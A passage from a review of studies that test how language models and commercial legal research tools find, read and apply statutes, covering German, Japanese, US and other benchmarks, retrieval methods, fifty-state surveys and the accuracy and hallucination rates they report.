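Three open models graded each essay from 0 to 100 against the reference solution, and the essay received the median of their scores. To check the grading, the researchers also submitted the reference solutions themselves, which scored 100, and solutions to the wrong case, which scored 0.

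With no legal text in the prompt, the 32 models scored between 4.8 and 76.4, with a median of 30.2. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 67.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash with 43.8. The models mostly cited too few provisions. On average, an essay cited only 14.5 provisions, and 56% of them also appeared in the reference solution.

Memorized solutions probably don't explain the high scores. The cases are unpublished, and the longest run of text that an essay shared with its own reference solution was typically seven words, compared with five for solutions to other cases.

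### What better search added

The researchers gave seven of the models provisions from a collection of 113,362 federal and Bavarian ones. A Qwen model first turned each case into three to five legal questions, and the program merged the word search and vector search results for all the questions. Other versions of the program reranked the results or asked a model to name likely provisions from memory and then looked up their text. The most elaborate version also searched headnotes (short summaries of court decisions) and fetched the provisions each decision relied on.

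Recall is the share of the provisions cited in the reference solutions that reached the prompt. Depending on the method, it ranged from 3.5% to 9.6% with ten results and from 8.5% to 23.9% with 50. The ten-result figures are low partly because an average solution cites 52 provisions, of which ten results can cover at most 19%. Naming provisions from memory had a recall of 9.0%, compared with 3.5% for plain search, but found slightly less of the state law.

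| Model | No law | Plain search, 10 provisions | Best search, 50 provisions | Provisions cited in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recall* | – | 3.5% | 23.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.8 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 34.0 | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6 | 28.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.8 | 29.3 | 30.6 | 35.6 |
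| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 21.5 | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

At each prompt size, the best method had nearly three times the recall of the worst, but the essays hardly improved. The largest gain from any search was DeepSeek's 4.1 points, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly with any method. That gain may be partly luck, since it is the largest among 56 combinations of model and method and the study did not correct for that many comparisons.

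Supplying the law (last column) raised every model's score, by 2.2 to 5.9 points and by 4.0 on average. Recall in this condition is 91.3% because the collection lacks most of the EU law and some of the state law that the solutions cite. Since having almost all the law helped so little, search could not have added much. If the benefit were proportional to recall, the best search would have added 1.0 point on average, and it added 1.1.

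### Which part of the supplied law helped

Three of the models also wrote essays with altered versions of the supplied law. The table shows the change in score compared with supplying no law.

| Model | Full text of all cited provisions | Only the ten most cited | Names of the provisions, without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +4.1 | +2.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +5.4 | +5.3 | +0.6 |
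| GPT-OSS 120B | +5.9 | +5.4 | 0.0 |

Paul and colleagues' experiment on Indian criminal law could not separate the effect of the sections' text from the effect of the hint that those sections were relevant. The last column separates the two. Here the hint alone barely helped, so the gain came from the wording of the law.

That column also helps with a flaw in the main comparison, which is that the two prompts differ in more than the law. The prompt with law adds instructions, for example that the selection is incomplete and that the model should still cite relevant provisions missing from it, and it drops three sentences from the other prompt. Essays written with the new instructions and only the names scored about the same as essays written with no law. The instructions therefore probably made little difference, unless they lowered scores and the list of names offset this.

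Gemma and GPT-OSS got nearly the whole benefit from ten well-chosen provisions. They gained almost nothing from the best search, which returned about 12 of the provisions in an average solution along with 38 others. Either those 12 were the less important ones, or the other 38 offset their benefit.

The two other tests suggest that the answer depends on the model. One added irrelevant provisions to the prompt, and the other shuffled the provisions, which normally appeared in order of how often they are cited. Each change reduced GPT-OSS's gain by between 2.4 and 3.8 points, but neither reduced Gemma's by more than 0.2. So for Gemma, the search probably missed the provisions that mattered most.

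The models also left much of the supplied law uncited. DeepSeek's essays cited 25.9% of the reference solution's provisions when the prompt contained no law and 41.4% when it contained those provisions. No other model cited a larger share. The graders were instructed to check citations, so some of the gain in score may come from the extra citations.

### Reciting statutes and writing essays

*GPBam* has a second task that tests memory alone. The model receives the name of a statute and a section number and has to reproduce that section's text. A program scores the result by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with the official version. The task covers 100 provisions that the reference solutions cite often and 100 that German courts cite often.

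The models that recited best also tended to write the best essays. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.92 on the first set of provisions and 0.81 on the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tasks put the 32 models in the same order.

Essay scores had a correlation of 0.92 with recitation of the statutes, but this doesn't prove that knowing the statutes by heart makes a model write better opinions. Stronger models are better at most things, and essay scores also had a correlation of 0.85 with a general index of model ability. Controlling for that index lowers the correlation with recitation to 0.75, which is still high. Some pairs of models don't fit the pattern. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash recited the first set slightly better than Claude Opus 5, but its essays scored nine points lower.

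The supplied-law condition tests more directly whether poor recall of the law's wording is the main obstacle, because it gives a model the text that it can't recite. With the text supplied, the spread between the seven models grew slightly, and DeepSeek's essays still scored 28.5 points below those Claude Opus 5 wrote without it. If recall were the main obstacle, the weaker models should have caught up.

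A possible explanation is that recitation is a sign of broader legal knowledge. If a provision appeared in a model's training data often enough for the model to recite it, the data probably also contained many court decisions and textbooks that explain how to apply it. Including the provision in the prompt does not supply those explanations.

### How far to trust the grades

Three language models, and no humans, graded the essays. They ranked the 32 models in almost the same order, but they could share a bias, and all three were also among the 32. Their scores differed most for the best essays. Claude Opus 5 averaged 70.1 from one grader and 90.5 from another.

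The researchers had Claude Opus 5 regrade 21 essays as an outside check. It ranked them much as the panel had but gave the better ones lower grades than the panel did. When the panel gave one essay ten points more than another, Opus 5 gave it about 5.6 points more. Its comments suggest that the panel was too lenient about invented provisions and reversed conclusions. Human grades would also have problems. *GPBam* mentions a German study in which the harshest and most generous markers of the same law examination answer differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

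Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote by far the best essays, but neither was among the seven models given the text of the law, so its effect on their essays is unknown. They may need the text less, as the strongest models seemed to on the Thai cases, or they may make better use of it.

### The Japanese bar examination

Human experts graded the answers in a smaller study of the same kind. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave three models 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 examinations. Seven members of a Japanese law faculty each graded one subject. In one condition, the prompt included earlier questions with sample answers. In another, it also included the text of the relevant statutes, which a legally trained researcher had chosen with the help of published answers.

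| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

The statutes added 6.7 points to Claude 3 Opus's score and about one point to each of the others. These gains are similar to those in *GPBam*, although the two scales aren't comparable. For Claude, the sample answers helped slightly more than the statutes.

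All three models are old, and none did well. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, and in the real examination a score below 25 is an immediate fail. Claude's average for each subject comes from only three answers and one grader. More than half of its gain from the statutes came from commercial and administrative law, while its score in constitutional law fell by a point.

The experts' comments suggest that putting the law in the prompt helped models cite the right statutes more than it helped them apply the law to the facts. Among the answers that received comments, the share criticized for missing or incorrect statutes fell from 34% to 17%, while the share criticized for applying the law poorly to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%. In the US tax cases, too, models given the right rule did not always apply it well.

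A law graduate then checked every law and precedent that the answers mentioned. About 15% of the references to laws were false, meaning that the law didn't exist as cited or didn't support the answer's claim. Of the references to precedents, 67% were false. Supplying statutes reduced the overall share of false references from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude and from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3. However, the prompt contained no court decisions, which the models got wrong most often.

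### What a statute leaves out

If Ana handed back her keys on the 1st but her lease ran to the 15th, the Deposit Act doesn't settle when her tenancy ended. If today is the 26th, her landlord is four days late counting from the 1st, but has ten days left counting from the 15th. If the state's highest court has held that a tenancy ends when the landlord accepts the keys, one sentence from that decision would settle the question.

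Courts also develop tests that no legislature wrote. US lawyers sort trademarks into five groups, from generic names such as "Salt" for salt to invented words. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks for language models, traces the groups to a court case, *Abercrombie & Fitch Co. v. Hunting World, Inc.* A court may also hold that a constitution prevents a statute from applying.

In Germany, scholars collect such decisions in commentaries, which explain the law provision by provision. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (2026) describes a program that drafts commentaries on four sections of the Civil Code from 4,555 rulings of the Federal Court of Justice. An expert rated the best version 4.4 out of 5 for relevance, structure and order, but its citations were the weakest part. The European Court of Human Rights publishes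 its own guides to its case law. In one condition of *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a model reads the guide on freedom of expression, writes out a method from it and then applies that method to a case.

Statutes are hard to search as well as hard to apply because they leave out this law. *GPBam* looked for doctrinal terms such as *Störerauswahl*, the choice of which responsible person the authorities should act against. These terms appeared in 38.5% of court decisions but only 0.39% of statute passages. A search for one of these concepts will therefore tend to miss the provision behind it.

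In its one test of case law, *GPBam* added the text of headnotes from court decisions to the prompt, which did not significantly improve any model's essays. The test was weak because the headnotes averaged 40 words, covered only Bavarian public-law courts from 2015 to 2020, and came from an automatic search that could easily have missed the decisive ruling.

### Full rulings or a lawyer's summary

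Wardas and Matthes (2025), in *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts*, supplied the right court decisions directly. They used 891 clauses from German employment contracts. Lawyers had labelled 697 as valid, 82 as unfair and 112 as void, meaning that existing law and court rulings make the clause ineffective. The models had to give each clause one of these labels, under three conditions:

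- no law in the prompt
- the full text of the laws and rulings that make the clause void or, for other clauses, two sources chosen at random, on the same topic where possible
- 24 short guidelines written by two lawyers, the same ones for every clause

One void clause forbids the employee to assign or pledge any pay to a third party. Under the matching guideline, a general ban on assigning or attaching an employee's claims is void if it appears in standard terms. The lawyers drew this guideline from one provision of the Civil Code and a 1978 ruling. A model given the full texts has to derive that rule itself, while a model given the guideline only has to recognize that it covers the clause.

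In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of the 112 void clauses that the model found, and the second is the share of its "void" verdicts that were correct.

| Model | No law | Full texts | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% / 42% | 37% / 73% | 80% / 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32% / 30% | 49% / 73% | 65% / 56% |
| Grok-2 | 30% / 22% | 49% / 81% | 82% / 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% / 33% | 54% / 55% | 71% / 56% |

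Both kinds of text helped every model. The models found many more of the void clauses with the guidelines than with the full texts, but all four also raised more false alarms. With the guidelines, GPT-4o found about 90 void clauses and wrongly called about 44 others void, compared with about 41 and 15 with the full texts.

Wardas and Matthes conclude that guidelines work better than full texts. Measured by F1 on the void clauses, GPT-4o did clearly better with guidelines (0.73 against 0.49) and Gemini somewhat better (0.62 against 0.54), but DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did about equally well with either. A law firm might still prefer the guidelines, since a missed void clause can expose it to liability, while a lawyer can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

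The paper's main measure is a weighted F1 score across all three labels. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.70 with no law to 0.72 with full texts and 0.80 with guidelines. A program that called every clause valid would score about 0.69, because 78% of the clauses are valid.

The guidelines had an advantage that they would not have in practice. The two lawyers wrote the 24 guidelines by sorting the void clauses in this dataset into groups and stating a rule for each, so every void clause in the test was certain to match one. A new contract may contain a clause that is void for a reason the guidelines don't cover.

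Length may explain some of the difference too. All 24 guidelines total about 650 words, whereas the average court ruling is 3,700, and models tend to do worse with longer prompts. The experiment had no condition with the statutes alone, so it can't show how much the rulings added.

The reasoning model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, called far too many valid clauses void. With no law in its prompt, it found 91% of the void clauses, but only 19% of its "void" verdicts were right. Guidelines raised those figures to 98% and 51%. Newer reasoning models may have a milder form of the same problem. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two others were less precise at detecting defective clauses than GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, but better at rewriting them.

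### Practice guides

Lawyers new to a field often turn to a practice guide, in which an expert explains how to handle one type of case in one jurisdiction. In *If You Give an LLM a Legal Practice Guide*, Doyle and Tucker (2024) put excerpts from such guides in models' prompts. The excerpts tended to help, but the models still failed many straightforward questions that Doyle and Tucker think any lawyer with the same excerpt would get right.

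The results also varied unpredictably between models and fields of law, and no model was consistently the best. Splitting a question into smaller ones sometimes helped and sometimes made the answers much worse. The early reasoning models o1 and o3-mini brought no consistent improvement. These models are all old now, and newer ones may avoid some of the failures. But a practice guide already contains much of the interpretation, so the failures can't be blamed on giving the models a bare statute without the case law.

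### A statute without its controlling case

If case law changes what a statute means in practice, supplying only the statute might mislead a model that would otherwise have remembered both. Kannan Murugapandian argues that this happens and calls it "statutory myopia". *Judgement Day* (Murugapandian, 2026), a conference talk based on his preprint, reports that accuracy on US legal questions fell from 87% with no legal text to 78% when he supplied the statutes but withheld the controlling case.

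*Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* (2026) describes an experiment with 239 *LegalBench* questions about hearsay, trademarks and whether a court has jurisdiction over a defendant. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question under three sets of instructions, with and without retrieved text, for a total of 4,302 answers. The search covered a collection of rules, constitutional amendments and Supreme Court cases, but a blacklist stopped it from returning one key authority for each subject.

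Nearly all of the loss came from the 94 hearsay questions, where accuracy fell from 77% to 56%. Accuracy fell by 2 points on the jurisdiction questions and did not fall on the trademark questions. The 21-point drop on hearsay is unlikely to be chance, even if one counts the nine answers to each question as one observation. Something in the retrieved text probably lowered accuracy, but there are good reasons to doubt that the missing case was responsible.

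Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that someone offers in court to prove that what it says is true. Suppose a witness to a crash shouts to a police officer that the red car ran the light, and a prosecutor wants to use those words to prove that it did. Three separate rules bear on this:

| Source | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence | Is the statement hearsay? | Yes |
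| Rule 803 | Does an exception let it in anyway? | Perhaps, as an excited utterance |
| *Crawford v. Washington*, a Supreme Court case | Does the Constitution still keep it out? | Perhaps, in a criminal trial |

Murugapandian's explanation is that, with Rule 803 in the prompt, the models ruled the statement admissible and failed to apply *Crawford*, which they had applied correctly from memory. But in the *LegalBench* task, a model only has to decide whether the evidence is hearsay. *Trace2Policy* (2026), which uses the same 94 questions, lists their five categories, such as statements made in court and conduct that isn't meant as a statement, and none concerns exceptions to the hearsay rule or the Constitution. So neither Rule 803 nor *Crawford* can change any of the correct answers.

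A simpler explanation is that Rule 803 distracted the models. A model given a list of exceptions may answer that the evidence is admissible when the question was whether it is hearsay. If so, the problem was irrelevant text, which can lower accuracy in many other experiments too, and adding *Crawford* to the prompt might have lowered it further. Murugapandian's own review of 25 wrong answers partly supports this explanation. He attributed 40% of them to retrieved text that was not relevant enough, and the rest to text that was relevant but incomplete.

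*Trace2Policy* shows that incomplete instructions can cause losses of this size on these questions, even without a conflict between a statute and a case. It gave models written instructions for spotting hearsay and revised them twice. The first revision raised accuracy on ordinary hearsay by 21 to 37 percentage points. But it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 92.9% to 50.0% on 14 questions about statements that were not offered to prove their content true. A second revision, which spelled out the distinction between these statements and hearsay, raised that accuracy to 100%.

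The trademark result also fits the theory poorly. Murugapandian presents trademark law as a subject where the statute is enough and no case overrides it, but the five categories the models had to use come from the *Abercrombie* case. If withholding case law were harmful in itself, accuracy should have fallen here too. Perhaps the models already knew the test well enough that they didn't need to be given it. He explains the small change on jurisdiction the same way.

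Some of the figures are also inconsistent. GPT-5, the most accurate of the three models, scored 86% without legal text, so the average of all three can't be 87%. His summary, *Reasoning Over Recall* (2026), calls the 87% "ensemble accuracy", so it may come from a vote among the models. The summary also reports a loss of accuracy in all three subjects, but the talk's slides show no change for trademarks.

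The finding about instructions doesn't depend on the role of *Crawford*. The three instructions told the models to follow the text strictly, to serve the law's purpose, or to focus on real-world results. Accuracy fell by up to 12.1 points under the first and by as little as 3.8 under the last. It makes sense that a model told to stick to the text is more easily misled by it, and someone building a legal tool could act on that. However, Murugapandian did no statistical tests, a limitation he acknowledges along with the artificial blacklist and the small number of tasks.

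His idea could still be right, but the experiment had only two conditions, and neither gave the model the missing court decision. A better test would use questions whose answers depend on a court decision, like the one about Ana's keys, and have models answer them with no text, with the Act alone, with the decision alone and with both. If statutory myopia is real, a model that has learned the decision should do worse with the Act alone than with no text, and adding the decision should restore its accuracy. Adding a condition with an unrelated statute of the same length would show whether any extra text lowers accuracy as much as the Act does.

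## Research tools tested on state codes

Suppose a tenants' group wants to know which US states give landlords 21 days or less to return a deposit. Someone has to answer the question from each of the fifty state codes and put the results in a table, which lawyers call a fifty-state survey. One provision is enough to support a "yes", but a "no" is safe only if nothing in the state's code provides otherwise, and a search that returns the best five or ten passages can't establish that.

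### A benchmark from the Labor Department

The US Department of Labor publishes a survey of this kind on unemployment insurance, the state programs that pay people who lose their jobs. About six lawyers spend roughly six months compiling the survey, which fills 200 pages. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned its 86 tables into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions with answers. For instance, a column headed "State Taxes" became a question about whether a claimant in a given state can have state income tax withheld from benefits.

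LaborBench also includes 1,272 yes-or-no questions. One of the department's tables lists only the states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. LaborBench asks about every state and treats a state's absence from that list as a "no". If the department's lawyers overlooked a state that belongs on the list, the answer key is wrong for that state.

For the experiments, Hariri and Ho collected state statutes and regulations and kept only those on unemployment insurance. Their search program matched each question against passages of up to 1,000 tokens, then put the full sections containing the five best matches in the prompt. They tested five models from 2024, mostly small ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

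Average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 53.6% without legal text and 65.6% with it, although only three of the models took the test without text. Retrieval mainly helped the models find provisions that exist. On questions whose correct answer was "yes", they were right 52% of the time without text and 81% with it. But the share of their "yes" answers that were correct rose only from 45% to 57%, so they still often reported rules that did not exist.

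### Good search, poor reading

The department doesn't publish the citations behind its tables, so Hariri and Ho checked 30 outputs by hand. The right provision was among the first five results 93% of the time. They report that accuracy in those cases was only 77%.

In the formula for a whole system's accuracy, *r* is then 0.93 and *a*₁ is 0.77. Perfect search would add at most 0.07 × 0.77, or about 5 percentage points, assuming the models got every question wrong when the search failed. Perfect reading of the provisions already found would add 0.93 × 0.23, or about 21 points.

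These figures are rough because there were only 30 outputs, and two of them may be swapped. If the right provision was in the prompt for 28 outputs, no whole number of correct answers comes to 77%. The paper also gives an accuracy of 79% for outputs that cited the right provision, but there were apparently 22 of those, and no whole number out of 22 comes to 79%. The percentages fit if they are swapped, so that 22 of the 28 outputs (79%) cited the right provision and 17 of those 22 (77%) gave the right answer. In that case, the models sometimes picked the wrong section out of five and sometimes misapplied the right one.

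On a question about Colorado law, Gemini wrongly distinguished the state's definition of an employer from the federal one. Colorado counts someone as an employer if they had a worker on 20 days, each in a different week, and the federal statute uses nearly the same words. Gemini took the threshold to be 20 days in Colorado and 20 weeks under federal law.

The 93% also doesn't measure how well the program would search a whole code, since it searched only unemployment law. In almost a fifth of cases, a model judged none of the five sections relevant. In those cases it answered "yes" to only 12% of the questions where "yes" was correct, because it treated the failed search as evidence that the state had no such law.

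### How STARA works

Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, in *What Is the Law?* (2025), describe a tool built for surveys, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA). It doesn't rank passages and keep the best few. Instead, a language model judges every provision that could be relevant:

1. A program splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records which section, chapter and title each belongs to. It then joins short related units and splits long ones, aiming for pieces of about 1,000 words.
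2. The program adds context to each piece: the headings above it, definitions of the terms it uses, text from relevant cross-references, and the beginning or end of any sentence that runs across several units.
3. The user describes what counts as relevant, with examples if possible, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria.
4. An optional keyword filter discards provisions without any of the likely terms. Several thousand usually remain.
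5. A model, Llama 3.3 70B in the original tests, compares each remaining piece with the criteria, decides whether it is relevant, gives its reasons and extracts the details the user wants.

The second step matters because a numbered unit may be only part of a sentence. One subparagraph of federal law begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and later mentions agencies moving into "the Corporation". Ordinary retrieval might return it with neighbouring text that doesn't explain its purpose. STARA adds the start of the sentence, which requires the President to send Congress a reorganization plan within 120 days, and the definition of "Corporation" (a federal development bank). A model can then identify the subparagraph as part of a report that Congress requires.

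In the same way, STARA would attach the definition of "security deposit" to section 1 of the Deposit Act, providing the text needed to answer the question about Ana's pet fee. STARA also attaches later text that modifies a provision, but Surani and colleagues don't explain how far away that text can be, so it's less certain that STARA would attach Carla's exception.

To see which parts of STARA's design help, the researchers had it search the United States Code for every federal crime and added its features one group at a time.

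| Version | Share of flagged provisions that create a crime | Share of known crimes found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text and basic instructions | 58% | 99.0% |
| With detailed criteria and examples | 76% | 98.7% |
| With the rest of split sentences | 96% | 98.4% |
| With headings, definitions and cross-references | 98% | 99.8% |

Every version found nearly all the crimes, so the added context mostly helped the model reject provisions that only resemble crimes, such as civil penalties. The first column comes from samples of 50 provisions, which are too small to distinguish the last two rows.

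The full system found 1,983 sections that create crimes, 514 more than the most thorough earlier count. But that count relied on searches for set phrases, and STARA's filter also uses keywords, so both could miss the same unusually worded crimes. Three commercial products did far worse on this task. Google's Deep Research found 14.4% of the known crimes, Westlaw's survey tool 7.2% and OpenAI's Deep Research 4.4%. Westlaw's tool also cited 121 provisions that do not exist.

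### STARA against Westlaw and Lexis

Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases, sell AI tools for fifty-state surveys. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested both tools and STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. Several of these researchers had helped build STARA or LaborBench.

| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" answers found |
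|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Ordinary retrieval, 2025 | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws that exist. The table's figures imply that about 42% of the official answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would score about 58%, the same as Westlaw AI.

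When asked whether Alaska can deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes. It cited four provisions, on child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits and the food stamp program's own collections. All four concern recovering or coordinating payments, but none allows this deduction, and a reader would have to check all four to find that out.

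The paper's abstract reports 70% accuracy for ordinary retrieval, not 66%, but the two figures seem to average different runs. The 66% row matches Hariri and Ho's average over all their retrieval runs, although its caption describes it as their best model. The 70% matches the average for Gemini, the model that did best. Their best single combination of search program and model reached 71.6%. STARA's lead over ordinary retrieval is 11 points when compared with that combination and 17 when compared with the 66% average.

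The comparison also put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage, because it accepts questions of at most 300 characters. One question was whether a state's rules on farm workers differ from the federal ones. STARA and Lexis+ AI received more than 1,500 characters of explanation, including what counts as a farm and which differences matter, while Westlaw AI got only the federal thresholds and the question. In another case, the other systems had to find provisions on alcohol and drug testing, but the printed Westlaw prompt is about which employers count when a state disqualifies someone for gross misconduct. This may be a printing error, since Afane and colleagues describe the questions as identical. If it isn't, some of Westlaw AI's answers were graded against the answers to a different question.

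Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000 characters, so length doesn't explain its low score. It may do worse because it tries to cover all the states at once. Asking about three states at a time changed 12 of 24 sampled answers and raised accuracy on the sample from 66% to 83%. STARA had more help than either of the other tools, with keyword filters written for each batch of five question types. It was also much slower, taking about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once.

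### Errors in the official answers

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers where the Labor Department had "no". Afane and colleagues checked all of them against the state codes and concluded that STARA was right in 135. In California, for example, the department listed financial hardship as the only ground for letting someone keep overpaid benefits, but the code also allows it when the person was not at fault and recovering the money would be unfair. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

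Of the other 46 answers, two cited the wrong state's law and 44 contained reasoning errors, many of them about expired rules that remain in the code. For example, Michigan's code still includes a rule setting benefits at 67% of after-tax weekly wages for benefit years that began before October 2000. The question didn't specify whether an expired rule counts, so STARA's "yes" is not clearly wrong.

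The researchers gave this full check only to STARA's apparent errors. By the original key, Westlaw AI had 596 wrong "yes" answers, too many to review, and Lexis+ AI had 97. For three of the 40 question types, the researchers checked the apparently wrong "yes" answers from all three tools. STARA was right in 7 of 9 cases, Lexis+ AI in 3 of 8 and Westlaw AI in 5 of 47.

The fair comparison is therefore between the uncorrected scores, but a full check would probably still leave STARA ahead. The 135 corrections affect 8% of the questions, so even a rival that had answered "yes" to all of them would gain only 8 points, reaching 66% for Westlaw AI or 72% for Lexis+ AI. The rivals may also have found laws that both STARA and the department missed, but nobody has checked. The lack of a check also favors STARA, because its "no" answers counted as right whenever they matched the department's.

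Some of the corrections are also judgement calls. The researchers gave STARA credit for identifying a Minnesota program because it is "functionally equivalent" to the self-employment assistance in the question, but a government lawyer might reasonably have left it out.

STARA missed 69 of the laws in the department's answer key. About a third of these came from two questions, on part-time work and on non-profit employers, where states' wording varies so much that the keyword filter probably discarded the right provisions. Other missed laws were not in the text STARA searched. Utah, Oregon and Nevada, for example, accept a search for part-time work under regulations or agency policy rather than a statute.

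### Other tests of legal research tools

An earlier, much-cited paper, Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), found that commercial legal AI tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Those tools have changed since. Subtracting the hallucination rate from 100% also doesn't give their accuracy, because an answer can be right while its citation is wrong.

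Newer models still make claims their sources don't support. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) found that the retrieved documents didn't support 8% to 29% of the claims in answers to 532 questions about Canadian case law. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim must be higher. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 8% chance of being unsupported, there is a 57% chance that at least one is.

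Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers to 200 US legal questions without knowing who had written them. The products scored 74% to 78% overall. The lawyers scored 69%, partly because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answers. ChatGPT was about as accurate (80%) as the three specialist products, but they cited better sources.

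Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's score did not fall. Only one question asked for a fifty-state survey, and none of the answers was good. One specialist product timed out, and another summarized a secondary source. The lawyers and ChatGPT answered correctly but cited only a handful of public sources.

Vals AI expects a dedicated survey tool to do much better on such questions, but the results for two such tools, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, give some reason to doubt that. Neither was in the Vals AI study. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* (Legal IT Insider, 2025) notes that all the market leaders were missing from it. Companies could also withdraw their products before publication.

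### Is search or the model the bottleneck?

Reading the law seems to have been the main problem on LaborBench, but Butler and Butler concluded from their 100 questions on Victorian criminal law that finding the right law mattered more. They tested every combination of three search models and two language models. Changing the search model moved average accuracy by up to 20 points, while changing the language model from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro moved it by only 1.6 points.

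That contrast depends on the models and questions they used. The two language models are about equally strong, so swapping them could hardly have made much difference, whereas the search models differed widely in how often they found the right passage. The questions were also deliberately worded differently from the passages, which makes search harder, and each was meant to be answerable from a single passage, which makes reading easier. The passages come from a handbook that explains the rules of criminal law, not from a code.

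Kanon 2, the model from Butler and Butler's company, did best in the Victorian test by a large margin. Zhao and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than the general-purpose models from Google and Alibaba on the Canadian questions, so its large lead may be specific to the Victorian questions.

The two results are compatible. On LaborBench, the search program searched only one field of one state's law and usually found the provision, so most of the errors came from the language model. In the Victorian test, two of the three search models missed the labelled passage almost half the time, and newer language models could use the passage well when they received it.

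### Agents that keep searching

An AI agent can search again if the first results are poor. In *Legal-R1* (2026), the model decides at each turn whether to look for statutes, similar criminal cases, or answer the question. The agent in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) first writes a research plan, then combines web searches with searches of a statute collection that tracks versions.

Research tools don't help if the model fails to search when it needs to. *LRAS* (2026) examined 705 Chinese law examination questions that a model had got wrong. Given the option to search, the model did so on only 28.7% of them, and searching corrected the answer in 28.7% of those cases, or 58 questions in total.

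Drozdov and colleagues, who work at Vals AI, tested 13 models from the first half of 2026 as research agents. Practising lawyers wrote 413 questions on US law, 288 of which involve interpreting a statute. The agents could search the web and a case-law database, open pages and search what they had saved. An answer passed only if it met all the lawyers' criteria, which averaged nine per question, and all its links led to the sources it named.

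| Model | Fully correct, without tools | Fully correct, with tools | Marks earned, without tools | Marks earned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4% | 31.2% | 50.3% | 82.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9% | 15.5% | 48.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

Tools greatly improved the results of even the strongest models. Some of the gain in fully correct answers may come from the rule about links, since a model without web access has to produce each web address from memory. The gain in marks is better evidence that the agents found law the models could not supply on their own.

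Most failed answers were mostly right, but what they missed was often important. On 29.5% of questions, the models missed at least one of the highest-weighted criteria, such as the central legal conclusion. They did worst when they had to reconcile several authorities or conflicting ones. On those questions, 20.4% of answers were fully correct, compared with 29.9% on other questions. More searching was not associated with better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns of any model, about 12 per question, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100.

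The closest test of newer agents on survey-like work uses court decisions and contracts instead of codes. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested agents on finding every relevant document in collections of thousands, in law and three other fields. One legal task was finding every contract clause of a certain type among 8,306. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an F1 of 64.4 out of 100. It found 81.9% of the relevant documents, compared with 62.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 69.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

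When the same models only had to sort 100 documents per task into relevant and irrelevant, their F1 was about 93. Much of the 30-point gap could come from how rare the relevant documents are, though Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of searching. Half of the 100 documents were relevant, compared with about 5% of the full collections. A model that misjudges 6% of relevant documents and 6% of irrelevant ones would have an F1 of 94 on the 100 documents but about 61 on the full collections, where its false positives would outnumber its correct finds. Rarity can't explain why the agents missed so many relevant documents, so search was also a problem.

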